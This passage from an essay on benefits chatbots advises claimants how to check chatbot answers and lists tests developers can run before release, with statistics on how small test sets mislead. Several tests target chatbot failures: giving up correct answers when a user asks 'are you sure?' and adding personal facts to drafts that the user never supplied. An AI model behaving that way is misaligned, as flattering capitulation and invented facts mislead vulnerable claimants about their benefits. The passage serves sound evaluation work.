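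This reply correctly identifies who should do the work, but they may not do it. Advisers are scarce and can't check answers for people who never reach them, and developers can use their terms of use to place the risk on users. Until that changes, a claimant who can't follow the whole procedure still needs a check she can do now.

A claimant can look for every deadline in her own letter and ask the agency or an adviser, "Is there an earlier deadline if I want to keep my payments?" If a chatbot tells her that she doesn't qualify, she can apply anyway and let the agency decide. She also has to confirm the facts about her own life, because nobody else can do that reliably. If she has a cognitive impairment, she may need a relative or adviser to go through them with her. She doesn't need to know any law to make these checks.

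### What a developer should test before release

An average accuracy score can hide the mistakes that harm claimants most. Before releasing a benefits chatbot, a developer should test at least the following.

- **Omitted deadlines and exceptions.** Ask about a letter that ends SSDI on medical grounds, and fail any answer that gives 60 days without the 10-day deadline.
- **Wording.** Ask each question in an agency's words and in everyday words, and measure the register gap.
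- **Place and date.** Ask the same question for Leeds and Glasgow, or for the day before and the day after a rule changes. Repeat the tests whenever benefit rates change.
- **Missing facts.** Leave out a fact that decides the case, such as a second source of income, and see whether the chatbot asks for it.
- **Extracted facts.** Compare each fact that the model records with the right one before any formula uses it. Include fortnightly pay, two bank accounts and a job that has ended.
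- **Missing sources.** Remove the page that contains the answer, and see whether the chatbot admits that it can't find one.
- **Challenges.** Ask "are you sure?" after right and wrong answers, and count how often the chatbot changes each.
- **Drafts.** Give the model notes with gaps in them, and count the personal facts that it adds.

People who know the rules should write the correct answers to the test questions, and the developer should keep some questions back so that nobody can tune the chatbot to them. The developer also needs to plant errors in some of the chatbot's answers and watch claimants and advisers use it, because a warning or a link to a source is of little use if few people notice the error or open the link.

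Small tests can give false reassurance. If a chatbot answers ten out of ten deadline questions correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, a developer needs about 300 varied questions with no errors. Even then, a service that answers 100,000 deadline questions a year could give almost 1,000 wrong answers. It therefore also needs a way for users to report mistakes and someone authorized to withdraw a faulty answer the same day.
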